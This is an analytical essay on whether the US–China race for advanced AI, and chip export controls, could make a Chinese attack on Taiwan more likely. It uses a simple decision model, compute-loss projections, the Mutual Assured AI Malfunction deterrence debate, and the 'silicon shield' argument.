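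Chips are also a poor match for oil. Japan's ships and aircraft burned oil, so every month of the embargo left it with less. Chips last for years, and China can add to its stock with domestic and smuggled ones. The controls slow the growth of Chinese computing power without reducing it. Running out of oil would have immobilised the Japanese navy, whereas a China short of AI chips would still have a working economy and a powerful military.

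Japan also went to war to use Indonesian oil itself, not to deprive the Americans of it. Although the Dutch wrecked many of their oil installations, Japanese engineers got much of the industry working again. TSMC's fabs would be far harder to restart, so the main benefit of an attack on Taiwan would be to deny them to the United States in the AI race.

A war with the United States would be more dangerous for China now than it was for Japan in 1941, when the United States had no nuclear weapons. But Beijing has claimed Taiwan for more than seventy years, while Japan had no long-standing claim to the Dutch East Indies, so Beijing needs less pressure from the embargo to attack.

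The strongest lesson from 1941 is that a government can accept terrible odds in war if it thinks peace will ruin it. Several Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States, but they went ahead because the alternative looked like slow economic collapse. Today's chip controls do not come close to threatening China with ruin, though a general trade embargo might.

### A simple model of the decision

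A short formula can separate the AI motive from Beijing's older ones. Let *b* be the Chinese leadership's belief, as a probability, that AI will be decisive, and *V* the value to it of not losing the race. Let *d* be the amount by which an attack on Taiwan would raise China's chance of avoiding that loss. *T* is the value that Beijing already puts on taking Taiwan, allowing for the chance of failure, and *C* is the expected cost of war. An attack pays if:

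*b* × *d* × *V* + *T* > *C*

With illustrative values of *b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2, *V* = 100 and *C* = 40, the AI term is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6. If *T* is 20, the total is 26, which is less than *C*, and China stays at peace. If *T* is 36, the total is 42, which exceeds *C*, and China attacks, though it would not have done so without the AI motive.

With these numbers, AI changes the decision only if *T* lies between 34 and 40. Below 34, China stays at peace despite the race, and above 40 it attacks even without it. With *T* at zero, the AI term would have to exceed 40 to cause a war, but it would reach only 20 even if the leadership were certain that AI would be decisive. AI can therefore tip a close decision toward war much more easily than it can cause a war alone.

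| Case | *b* | *d* | *V* | AI term | *T* | Total, against *C* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak existing motive | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 6 | 20 | 26: no attack |
| Strong existing motive | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 6 | 36 | 42: attack |
| No existing motive, certain that AI is decisive | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20: no attack |
| No existing motive, losing would be catastrophic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 700 | 42 | 0 | 42: attack |

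The last row is the strongest case for AI as the sole cause of an attack. At the original values of *b* and *d*, losing the race would have to be almost 17 times as bad as the war. A leadership might hold such an extreme view if it expected an American superintelligence to end its rule. But a war with the United States could go nuclear and end its rule too, so whatever makes *V* enormous is likely to make *C* very large as well.

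Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, has since argued that AGI would not threaten a nuclear power's survival in this way. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he says a disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons where missile defences would not help. North Korea has a tiny economy and still deters invasion. If China's leaders share this view, *V* is much smaller than the race scenarios imply, because losing the race would leave China poorer and weaker but still able to deter an attack.

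The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose *T* is 36, and Beijing expects its military build-up to reduce the cost of war from 40 to 30 within five years. Attacking now yields a net gain of 2, including the AI term. Waiting yields 36 − 30 = 6 even if China gets no benefit in the AI race, so a patient government would wait. This may be why a state can want territory badly for decades without fighting for it.

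AI could also make waiting less attractive without being decisive worldwide. Fearon guesses that once more than one country has AGI, it will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers are exposed as they cross open ground. Troops crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. If Beijing expected AI-guided drones and missiles to make an invasion much harder by the early 2030s, raising *C* from 40 to 50, waiting would be worth 36 − 50 = −14, and an attack now would look better. Beijing would not need to believe in superintelligence to reason this way. But the premise that AI will favour defenders is contested. Fearon also warns that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable US forces early in an attack, which would favour waiting if China expected to get that capability soon.

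### Cheaper ways to stay in the race

An attack on Taiwan has to be compared with everything else China could do about falling behind. Suppose China has a 50% chance of avoiding defeat in the AI race if it does nothing special, and a 70% chance if it attacks Taiwan. That gives the *d* of 0.2 used above. Now suppose that stealing American models would raise the chance to 62%. An attack would then improve on theft by only 8 percentage points, so *d* falls to 0.08, the AI term falls from 6 to 2.4, and a *T* of 36 is no longer enough.

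Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to. Karl Mueller's chapter in the same RAND collection describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which Beijing lets the Americans reach AGI first, copies the results through espionage, and tries to make better use of them. Under this strategy, a preventive attack would be counterproductive because it would damage the research China hoped to copy.

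A lagging state could also choose cyberattacks or covert sabotage instead of an invasion. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI require so little that a state might try them even with a small chance of success. That reasoning does not apply to an invasion. A government afraid of losing could also speed up its own AI development. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that each side will be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other does. That would be dangerous for everyone, but it would not involve Taiwan.

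These alternatives do not always reduce *d*. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States, because it has less computing power to run them. A stolen model would then be more useful if China could also shrink the American advantage in chips, so theft and an attack on Taiwan could reinforce each other. Better security at American labs could also make an attack more attractive by removing an easier option. Delaney lists somewhat weaker lab security as a possible policy for people who want to keep sabotage below the level of missile strikes, though it would also make powerful models easier to steal.

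### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of sabotage between AI rivals is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore disable such a project before it was finished, by anything from corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. Since every government could foresee this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

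MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after being attacked, but it works differently. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur acts before the weapon exists, so it needs neither an arsenal that can survive an attack nor proof of who attacked whom.

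*Superintelligence Strategy* treats Taiwan mainly as a weakness in the American chip supply. It recommends making AI chips in the United States in case China invades or blockades the island. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to presenting the supply chain as a target when they write that powerful states could block it for months or years. Delaney ranks six forms of sabotage that China might use, from cyberattacks through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the United States, but none of the six is an attack on Taiwan.

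Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In this respect, TSMC's main fabs in Taiwan are a more practical target for China, because they are within range of its conventional missiles and destroying them would not require an attack on American soil.

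An attack on Taiwan, however, would be a poor way to threaten American AI companies into restraint. MAIM relies on states escalating gradually to show which AI projects they will not tolerate. If China damaged a data centre during a suspicious training run, Washington could probably work out the message. But because of the older dispute over Taiwan, Washington would reasonably assume that a blockade was meant to gain control of the island, which makes it hard for Beijing to use one to send a narrower signal about AI. Pausing a training run would also not obviously end the crisis.

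Critics doubt that MAIM would work even without this complication. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear launch, an unmistakable event that demands a response. American companies could add computing power gradually without giving China an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing their own successors without human help would be a clear enough line. They add that vague threats can also deter: US generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about deterrence, but vague limits also leave more room for a war that neither side intended.

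Spying may not settle the matter either. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks AI could improve itself to superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years. They accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race itself rather than their proposal. The race would be equally dangerous for Taiwan whichever side is right about the cause.

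A lagging state would also have to weigh the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so even milder sabotage could be frightening to attempt. Mazarr worries that two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would create a hair-trigger balance. He wants both to promise not to attack each other's AI, and he wants AI infrastructure made harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. In the model, resilience lowers *d*, while threats of retaliation raise *C*. Mueller cautions that an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. If the United States hardened its data centres but left its chip supply in Taiwan, the fabs could become relatively more tempting targets.

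Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The probability of all three is about 25%. The first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage, which is high, but this would presumably consist mostly of cyberattacks and covert action. The figures are one researcher's judgement and do not directly concern Taiwan.

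*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is RAND's most direct study of the question. It sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, and found that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The low probability of war does not contradict Delaney, since a state can sabotage AI without starting a war.

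The finding about monopolies suggests that some of the danger lies outside the hawks' argument. If the United States reached AGI first, it would be more likely than China to attack, in order to stop China from catching up. Taiwan could still become involved, as in the scenario where China blockades the island after American cyberattacks, but Washington would have moved first.

Mueller and Delaney also allow that a war over Taiwan could come first and lead to attacks on AI that neither side would make in peacetime, a possibility already raised on LessWrong.

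### The values that theory cannot supply

None of these theories can determine *b*, because it depends on what a few people in Beijing believe. Those people could be wrong about AI and still act on their beliefs. Import AI, a newsletter, summed up the revised version of Burdette and Demelash's study by saying that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close AGI is, and that faster, more open progress could reduce that danger. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages everyone to cut corners. Better information could push *b* either way, because it might calm leaders who had overestimated AI or alarm those who had ignored it.

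*T* is just as hard to observe. China's restraint so far suggests that *T* has been lower than *C*, or that waiting has looked better than attacking, but does not show how close the decision has been. In the model, a leadership with a *T* of 5 and one with a *T* of 33 would behave the same way, even after adding an AI motive worth 6. Speeches about unification do not settle the value of *T*, since a government has reasons to sound determined even when it is not.

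Of the three unknowns, *d* depends least on private beliefs. Analysts can estimate how many chips would stop arriving, how long existing data centres would keep their value, and how much computing power China would lose in the same war. Those quantities limit how much an attack could help China in the race, although Beijing would act on its own estimates.

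## How much computing power each side would lose

A war over Taiwan would stop most new AI chips from reaching the United States, but American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. China's gain from the cutoff would depend on how quickly new shipments would otherwise have added to those chips and how much of the race remained.

### Installed chips and new ones

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would provide the same processing power. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement that provides the figures behind the *AI 2027* scenario, projected that the world would have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. Factories would make 60 million of those in 2027, more than in all earlier years combined.

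Actual growth has been similar. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. A country that got no new chips for a month would have about 7% less compute than it expected, and after a year without new chips it would have less than half of what it expected.

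Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the shares are nearly the same in August 2027, with American companies holding 70% of the world's compute and China 10%. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

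An attack on Taiwan would not directly reduce America's existing stock of chips, though some would fail over time and spare parts would run short. Some of China's compute is less secure, because Chinese companies rent it in foreign data centres that could cut them off at once. Dean assumed that nearly a third of the compute China used in late 2024 belonged to owners elsewhere, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore, though smugglers may have moved some of those chips into China. If China lost a third of its compute in this way in August 2027, the American lead would grow from 7:1 to 10.5:1 before the loss of the fabs had any effect.

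### From the fab to the data centre

Fighting would strand the unpackaged dies in Taiwan, but customers might still receive chips for up to two months after an attack, because TSMC packages dies about eight weeks before a finished chip ships. Server makers and data centres would then need time to install them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for such a lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips.

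After that, the United States would depend on factories outside Taiwan, most obviously TSMC's Arizona site, but demand is growing faster than the site. Dean projected that the total area of AI chips produced would grow about 2.8-fold between 2025 and 2027, which implies more than 90,000 wafers a month. Arizona's one working fab could supply only a small part of that, and its chips might still need packaging in Taiwan.

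Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips, but they could not simply take over Nvidia's orders. Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for another company's process, order new masks (stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and work through a period of high defect rates. It would also have to outbid customers who had already reserved the capacity. Most advanced capacity still goes to other kinds of chip, so some could be switched to AI chips. But Dean thought AI could need up to about 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027.

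American fabs also need supplies from China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), and China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Beijing could stop these exports as soon as a war began. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls self-sufficiency unrealistic for the US chip industry and recommends approving second suppliers in advance and stockpiling minerals.

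RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concluded that the United States would have no good options if China took Taiwan, whether peacefully or by force, because nobody had invested in alternative fabs beforehand. The fabs in Arizona have since weakened that conclusion slightly. The United States would probably lose more than 80% of its new supply of computing power in the first year of a war that began in 2027. A loss of 80% is more realistic for a war that began around 2030, when more of the Arizona site should be open.

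### A worked example

Suppose China attacks in August 2027, as the hawks in *AI 2027* want. American companies start with 70 units of compute and China with 10. Without a war, both totals would grow 2.25-fold a year, the average rate in Dean's forecast. For illustration, assume that the United States immediately loses 80% of its new supply and that China loses none. After *t* years:

US compute = 70 × [1 + 0.2 × (2.25^*t* − 1)]

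Chinese compute = 10 × 2.25^*t*

| Time since the attack | US, had there been no attack | US, after the attack | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| Four months | 92 | 74 | 13 | 5.7 to 1 |
| One year | 158 | 88 | 23 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Two years | 354 | 127 | 51 | 2.5 to 1 |

The American total would keep growing, but more slowly, while China's would grow at its old pace. The United States was adding seven times as much compute as China, so with only a fifth of that supply left, it would still add 1.4 times as much. At this level of loss, the American lead in total compute would shrink towards 1.4 to 1, but China would not catch up.

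After four months, when superintelligence arrives in the scenario's race ending, American companies would have 19% less compute than they would have had in peacetime. If superintelligence required a fixed amount of computation, the attack would delay it by only about two weeks, because much of the work would already be done. Chips already on their way to customers would shorten the delay further.

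OpenBrain could also make up the loss by taking compute away from its customers. In Dean's forecast, the leading company spends 18% of its compute on serving outside users in the third quarter of 2027. Moving all of that to research would roughly cancel the December shortfall, though the company would give up most of its income. An attack on the fabs would therefore be close to useless for stopping an American superintelligence that was four months away.

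### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on four guesses: how soon the cut takes effect, how large it is, how quickly compute is growing and how much China loses. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Assumptions | After four months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.7 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| American deliveries continue for two months | 6.3 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
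| United States loses 95% of new supply | 5.4 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Compute grows only 1.25-fold a year | 6.6 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| China loses a third of its new supply | 6.2 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| China loses three-quarters of its new supply | 6.9 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |

A larger cut makes little difference in the first few months but a large difference later. In this model, if the United States lost 95% of its new supply and China lost nothing, the two countries would have equal computing power after about two years and ten months. China can catch up only if the American loss exceeds about 86%, because below that the United States still adds more compute each month than China does.

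A longer race helps China because a cut in chip supply has more time to take effect. But compute may also grow more slowly in a longer race, which would make the cut less damaging. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, annual growth has slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the industry cannot get enough of the machines that print the finest circuits. At 1.25-fold growth, a year's new chips make up only a fifth of the stock. If China stopped them, the US would still have a 5 to 1 lead in compute two years later. A cut would therefore help China most if superintelligence were still several years away but chip supply were growing fast.

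The assumption that China loses nothing is the least realistic of the four, because some of its chips come from the same Taiwanese fabs. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate draws partly on US indictments and press reports, and it excludes the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trade statistics offer some independent support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

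*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its lead in computing power. In a war, Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and it would still have chip production in Arizona and at Intel. The post describes the balance as uncertain and dependent on how quickly each country can expand its own production.

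Estimates from 2026 strengthen the argument. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Dean estimated that Nvidia accounted for about 60% of the world's AI compute production in 2023 and 2024. If that share still holds, Huawei makes at most about 2.4% of the world total. For the original example to hold, China would have to make about 10% at home, roughly four times as much. Other Chinese companies make AI chips, but probably not enough to fill the gap. The bottom row of the table, in which China loses three-quarters of its new supply and the American lead hardly changes, is closer to present conditions.

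Chinese chips also need foreign memory. Without it, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. A war that drew in South Korea, or led it to enforce the controls more strictly, could reduce Chinese production even if no Chinese fab was damaged. If each side attacked the other's fabs until neither could make chips, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would stay at 7 to 1. The LessWrong post suggests that the larger American stock might then be an advantage.

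Trade policy could change this balance. In the year before Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* appeared, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China because tighter US controls had interrupted Nvidia's sales. Nvidia was then preparing to export its more powerful H200. Every H200 sold to China adds to its stock and helps it in the race, but if China relied on continued deliveries, it would also lose more by attacking Taiwan. Tighter controls keep China's stock small but push it to build a supply that would survive a war. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China became independent of Taiwanese manufacturing before the United States did.

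### How long a war would delay AGI

The LessWrong reader who added an invasion to the *AI 2027* story also simulated the race month by month. In the simulation, an invasion in March or November 2026 cuts the flow of chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, or 92% to 94%. The US government responds by giving OpenBrain its rivals' compute, and China steals Agent-2 in January 2027. The speed of research is proportional to compute in one version of the simulation and to the square root of compute in the other, where a company needs four times as many chips to work twice as fast.

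Under the square-root rule, the United States stays ahead despite the invasion if China fails to steal the model. If China steals it, the United States leads by eight months after a November invasion and by three months after a March one. Under the proportional rule, OpenBrain and DeepCent end up level in 2028. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops and makes its AI safe, but the reader concluded that an invasion would probably leave it too little time to do so.

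The simulation gives China far too much computing power. The reader writes that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, but the code reduces only OpenBrain's supply. DeepCent's compute grows fivefold a year throughout, more than twice the world rate, even though Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Both invasion dates have also passed. The exercise does show that much depends on whether American companies pool their chips.

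The worked example can test this. In August 2027, OpenBrain has only 20 of the 70 American units, while DeepCent already uses nearly all of China's 10. Suppose that superintelligence is further off than in the story, and that reaching it takes as much computation as OpenBrain would do in the next two years of peace. Suppose also that both companies use their chips equally well and that the United States loses 80% of its new supply in an attack.

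| Case | OpenBrain finishes after | DeepCent finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24 months | 33 months |
| Attack; China loses no new supply | 36 months | 33 months |
| Attack; China loses three-quarters of its new supply | 36 months | 47 months |
| Attack; OpenBrain gets all American compute; China loses no new supply | 15 months | 33 months |

China wins only if it keeps its own supply and the American companies stay divided. If Washington responded by giving all the country's chips to OpenBrain, the attack could bring superintelligence forward by nine months. Real companies could not combine their data centres as quickly or completely, but even partial pooling would help a lot. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside the frontier labs, so the United States has a large reserve, while China in the story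 has already used most of its own.

Pooling can happen only once, however, and a longer war would make rebuilding chip production more important. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In the original example, a 20-month interruption would reduce the American lead to about 2.8 to 1 before it began to recover.

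The 15-year figure is best read as a worst case, because it assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its engineers and the materials it supplies to fabs elsewhere, and dates from before Arizona was producing in volume. Even 20 months may be too short for AI chips, though, because they require matching TSMC's technology, not just replacing its output. Forecasters on the Effective Altruism Forum expected the loss of TSMC to delay transformative AI by a few years. They also noted that Samsung would be less useful as a substitute if Nvidia's orders already filled its fabs when war began.

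All these estimates are mainly about the shortage of chips, but a war would also be an economic disaster. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), puts the cost of a US–China war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. AI companies and their backers are spending close to $1 trillion a year on data centres and equipment, according to Epoch AI, and could hardly sustain that in such a slump. The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz was a far milder shock, which disrupted a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. Epoch AI did not expect a prolonged conflict there to affect the growth of AI compute much unless the war escalated dramatically.

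China's economy might suffer more than America's from the same shortage. Using tables of what each industry buys from the others, Epoch AI estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in the supply of chips of all kinds. Chinese leaders who wanted to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan would have to accept that damage. They would also need the race to last at least another year or two, American companies not to pool their chips, and Chinese fabs to replace most of the chips that China now buys or smuggles.

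## Whether chip dependence protects Taiwan or makes it a target

Craig Addison, a Hong Kong journalist, coined the term "silicon shield". In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), he predicted that Beijing would hesitate to disrupt an economy that supplied so much of the world's computer hardware. The world now needs Taiwanese chips far more than it did then. But US export controls have cut China off from the best of them, which may give Beijing a reason to attack.

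### Two versions of the shield

Addison's version relied mainly on America's need for Taiwanese computer hardware. Taiwan was then the world's third-largest producer, and companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco depended on its factories. He thought the United States would very probably fight to protect those supplies, as it had fought Iraq in 1991 largely to protect Kuwait's oil. In a longer piece for the Taipei Times in May 2001, he called American intervention certain. President George W. Bush had just said that US forces would defend Taiwan, and Addison expected the heads of Dell and Cisco to press him to do so.

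The Kuwait comparison is less reassuring than Addison intended. Iraq invaded even though the world needed Kuwait's oil, because Saddam Hussein had concluded Western countries would not interfere. A shield of this kind works only if the attacker believes the customers will fight. American protection of Taiwan also began long before the island made chips, when Harry Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950.

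Another version of the argument rests on China's own need for the chips. It holds only if China relies on Taiwan's chips, a war would stop the supply, and Chinese leaders care enough about the loss to give up or postpone something they want. The second condition is the easiest to accept. Bloomberg Economics expects a full blockade to keep chips from leaving Taiwan and materials from entering, and chip inventories would run down within weeks. A war could also damage the fabs, cut off their power and water, and keep engineers at home.

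### What China still buys from Taiwan

The export controls weaken the first condition for AI chips. A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has little to lose if TSMC stops making them. But the controls keep changing. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) reports that the Trump administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case in January 2026 and has since cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance.

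Most of China's electronics industry uses other chips, which it can still buy. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor get phone processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and TSMC makes most of those. Huawei is better protected because it has its own suppliers. Makers of cars and household appliances need older chips, and Taiwan has nearly a third of the world's capacity to make them. Dependence on Taiwan for older chips should shrink, because China is on course to become the largest producer of them, according to *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024).

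Bloomberg Economics estimated how much output each economy would lose in the first year of a blockade or a US–China war. The estimates combine the effects of chip shortages, lost trade and shocks to financial markets.

| Economy | Loss in a blockade | Loss in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| South Korea | not given | 23% |
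| Japan | not given | 14.7% |
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |

A blockade of Taiwan would cost China nearly three times as large a share of its economy as it would cost the United States, and would do China about four-fifths as much economic damage as a war. The losses would come mostly from the chip shortage and less from the tariffs each side would impose. This is good evidence that China still depends on Taiwan, whatever export controls have done to its AI companies.

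In a war, China would stop exporting its own chips. That would limit the shortage in its factories to about 30%, while production elsewhere would fall by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips. China's economy would still shrink more than America's because it would lose trade with its main partners.

The figures are rough. Both scenarios last a year, although Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to end much sooner and considers a war of a few months plausible. American losses could be larger than the table shows, because the model leaves out Chinese minerals and may understate a crash in AI shares. A government trying to slow American AI might welcome such a crash, but the conflict would also push its own economy into a deep slump.

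### Whether the losses would stop Beijing

Addison recognised that the shield depends on what leaders understand. He doubted that PLA officers knew how much the world's electronics companies relied on Taiwan. He had more faith in Jiang Zemin, then China's president. Jiang was an engineer and a former minister of electronics, and his son was a partner in a Shanghai chip venture.

Leaders can foresee the economic damage of a war and still choose to fight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming society. On this view, if China chose to attack, it would already have accepted the economic damage. Roger Cliff (2022), a researcher at the US Army War College, similarly said in a podcast that people, goods and money already cross the strait with few restrictions,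 so China's main gain from unification would be symbolic, and outsiders cannot put a monetary value on it. He thinks Chinese leaders would accept almost any damage to prevent the permanent loss of Taiwan, because they could lose power if they failed.

This objection is convincing when Beijing believes it is about to lose Taiwan permanently, but weaker when the motive for attacking is AI. Leaders who attacked because they feared falling behind the United States would be trying to protect China's wealth and military strength, and losing a tenth of the economy would damage both. Chip dependence should therefore deter the hawks in *AI 2027* more than it would deter leaders reacting to a declaration of independence.

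### Seizing the fabs or denying them to others

China could aim to seize Taiwan's fabs and make chips for itself, or only to deny their output to the United States. It would need the fabs intact for the first aim, but it would achieve the second even if they were destroyed.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) is mainly about denial. It cites signs that the shortage of AI chips already hurts Chinese companies. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, delayed a model because it lacked chips. If Chinese leaders came to think the gap with the United States was becoming permanent, an attack on Taiwan might look like a way to achieve unification and slow American AI at once.

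Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that the opportunity to hurt the United States by cutting off Taiwan's chips will not last. They did not expect the country to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, but its dependence is shrinking, which gives a government that wants to cut off the supply a reason to act early.

The article gives several reasons not to overstate this motive. Politics would still matter most to Beijing, China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about the PLA. Chinese leaders may also think Americans exaggerate how close AGI is. The article reasons from incentives and cites no Chinese official who favours attacking Taiwan to slow American AI, so it gives more support to the claim that AI adds to Beijing's motives than to the claim that AI would cause a war.

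The denial motive also complicates Addison's version of the shield. American dependence on Taiwan gives Washington a reason to defend the island and Beijing a reason to cut it off, and new fabs in Arizona weaken both. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, thinks the fabs make war more likely on balance. In remarks carried by FTV News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, he argued that China would expect the United States not to bother defending Taiwan if America had its own chips.

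How moving chip production to Arizona would affect the risk of war depends on why China would attack. If the aim were to cripple American AI, the Arizona plants would make an attack less useful, which could make war less likely. If Beijing wanted Taiwan for older reasons of sovereignty, the plants would do little to reduce its motive but might make America less willing to fight, which could make war more likely.

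### Why captured fabs would probably stop

If China captured TSMC's fabs undamaged, it probably could not keep them running at full capacity. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print patterns on silicon. These machines need frequent maintenance, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

ASML may also be able to switch off its EUV machines from abroad. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a Bloomberg report from May 2024, cited unnamed people who said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. The same people said the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so a captured fab could fail even without a remote shutdown. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself, which might keep the machines going a little longer.

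TSMC needs other foreign products besides EUV machines. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that deposit very thin layers of material and detect tiny defects. Japanese companies supply photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that hold the circuit pattern. Most of the software for designing chips comes from the United States. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, needs German lasers and optics.

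Chip production also depends on staff. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, suggest that the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. Some engineers would flee, refuse to work or sabotage equipment. Collins and Erickson think output could collapse even if the engineers stayed but stopped making an extra effort, because TSMC's success depends on exceptional precision.

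The main uncertainty is how long foreign governments would keep up sanctions. Yadav and Reason doubt that they could do so while the sanctions were also damaging their own economies. China might also get some use from the fabs without foreign help. Chinese engineers have made advanced phone chips with older ASML machines, so they might be able to restart some of TSMC's older production lines. These would be much less useful for AI than the lines that make Nvidia's chips.

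### Supply chains as a deterrent

Pham and Scholten think this dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan. If TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a strong incentive to seize the fabs and catch up with the West in one step. As things stand, an invader would get factories that no longer worked. They call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. Conquerors of oilfields or farmland have had a better chance of using what they took, as Japan did after 1941.

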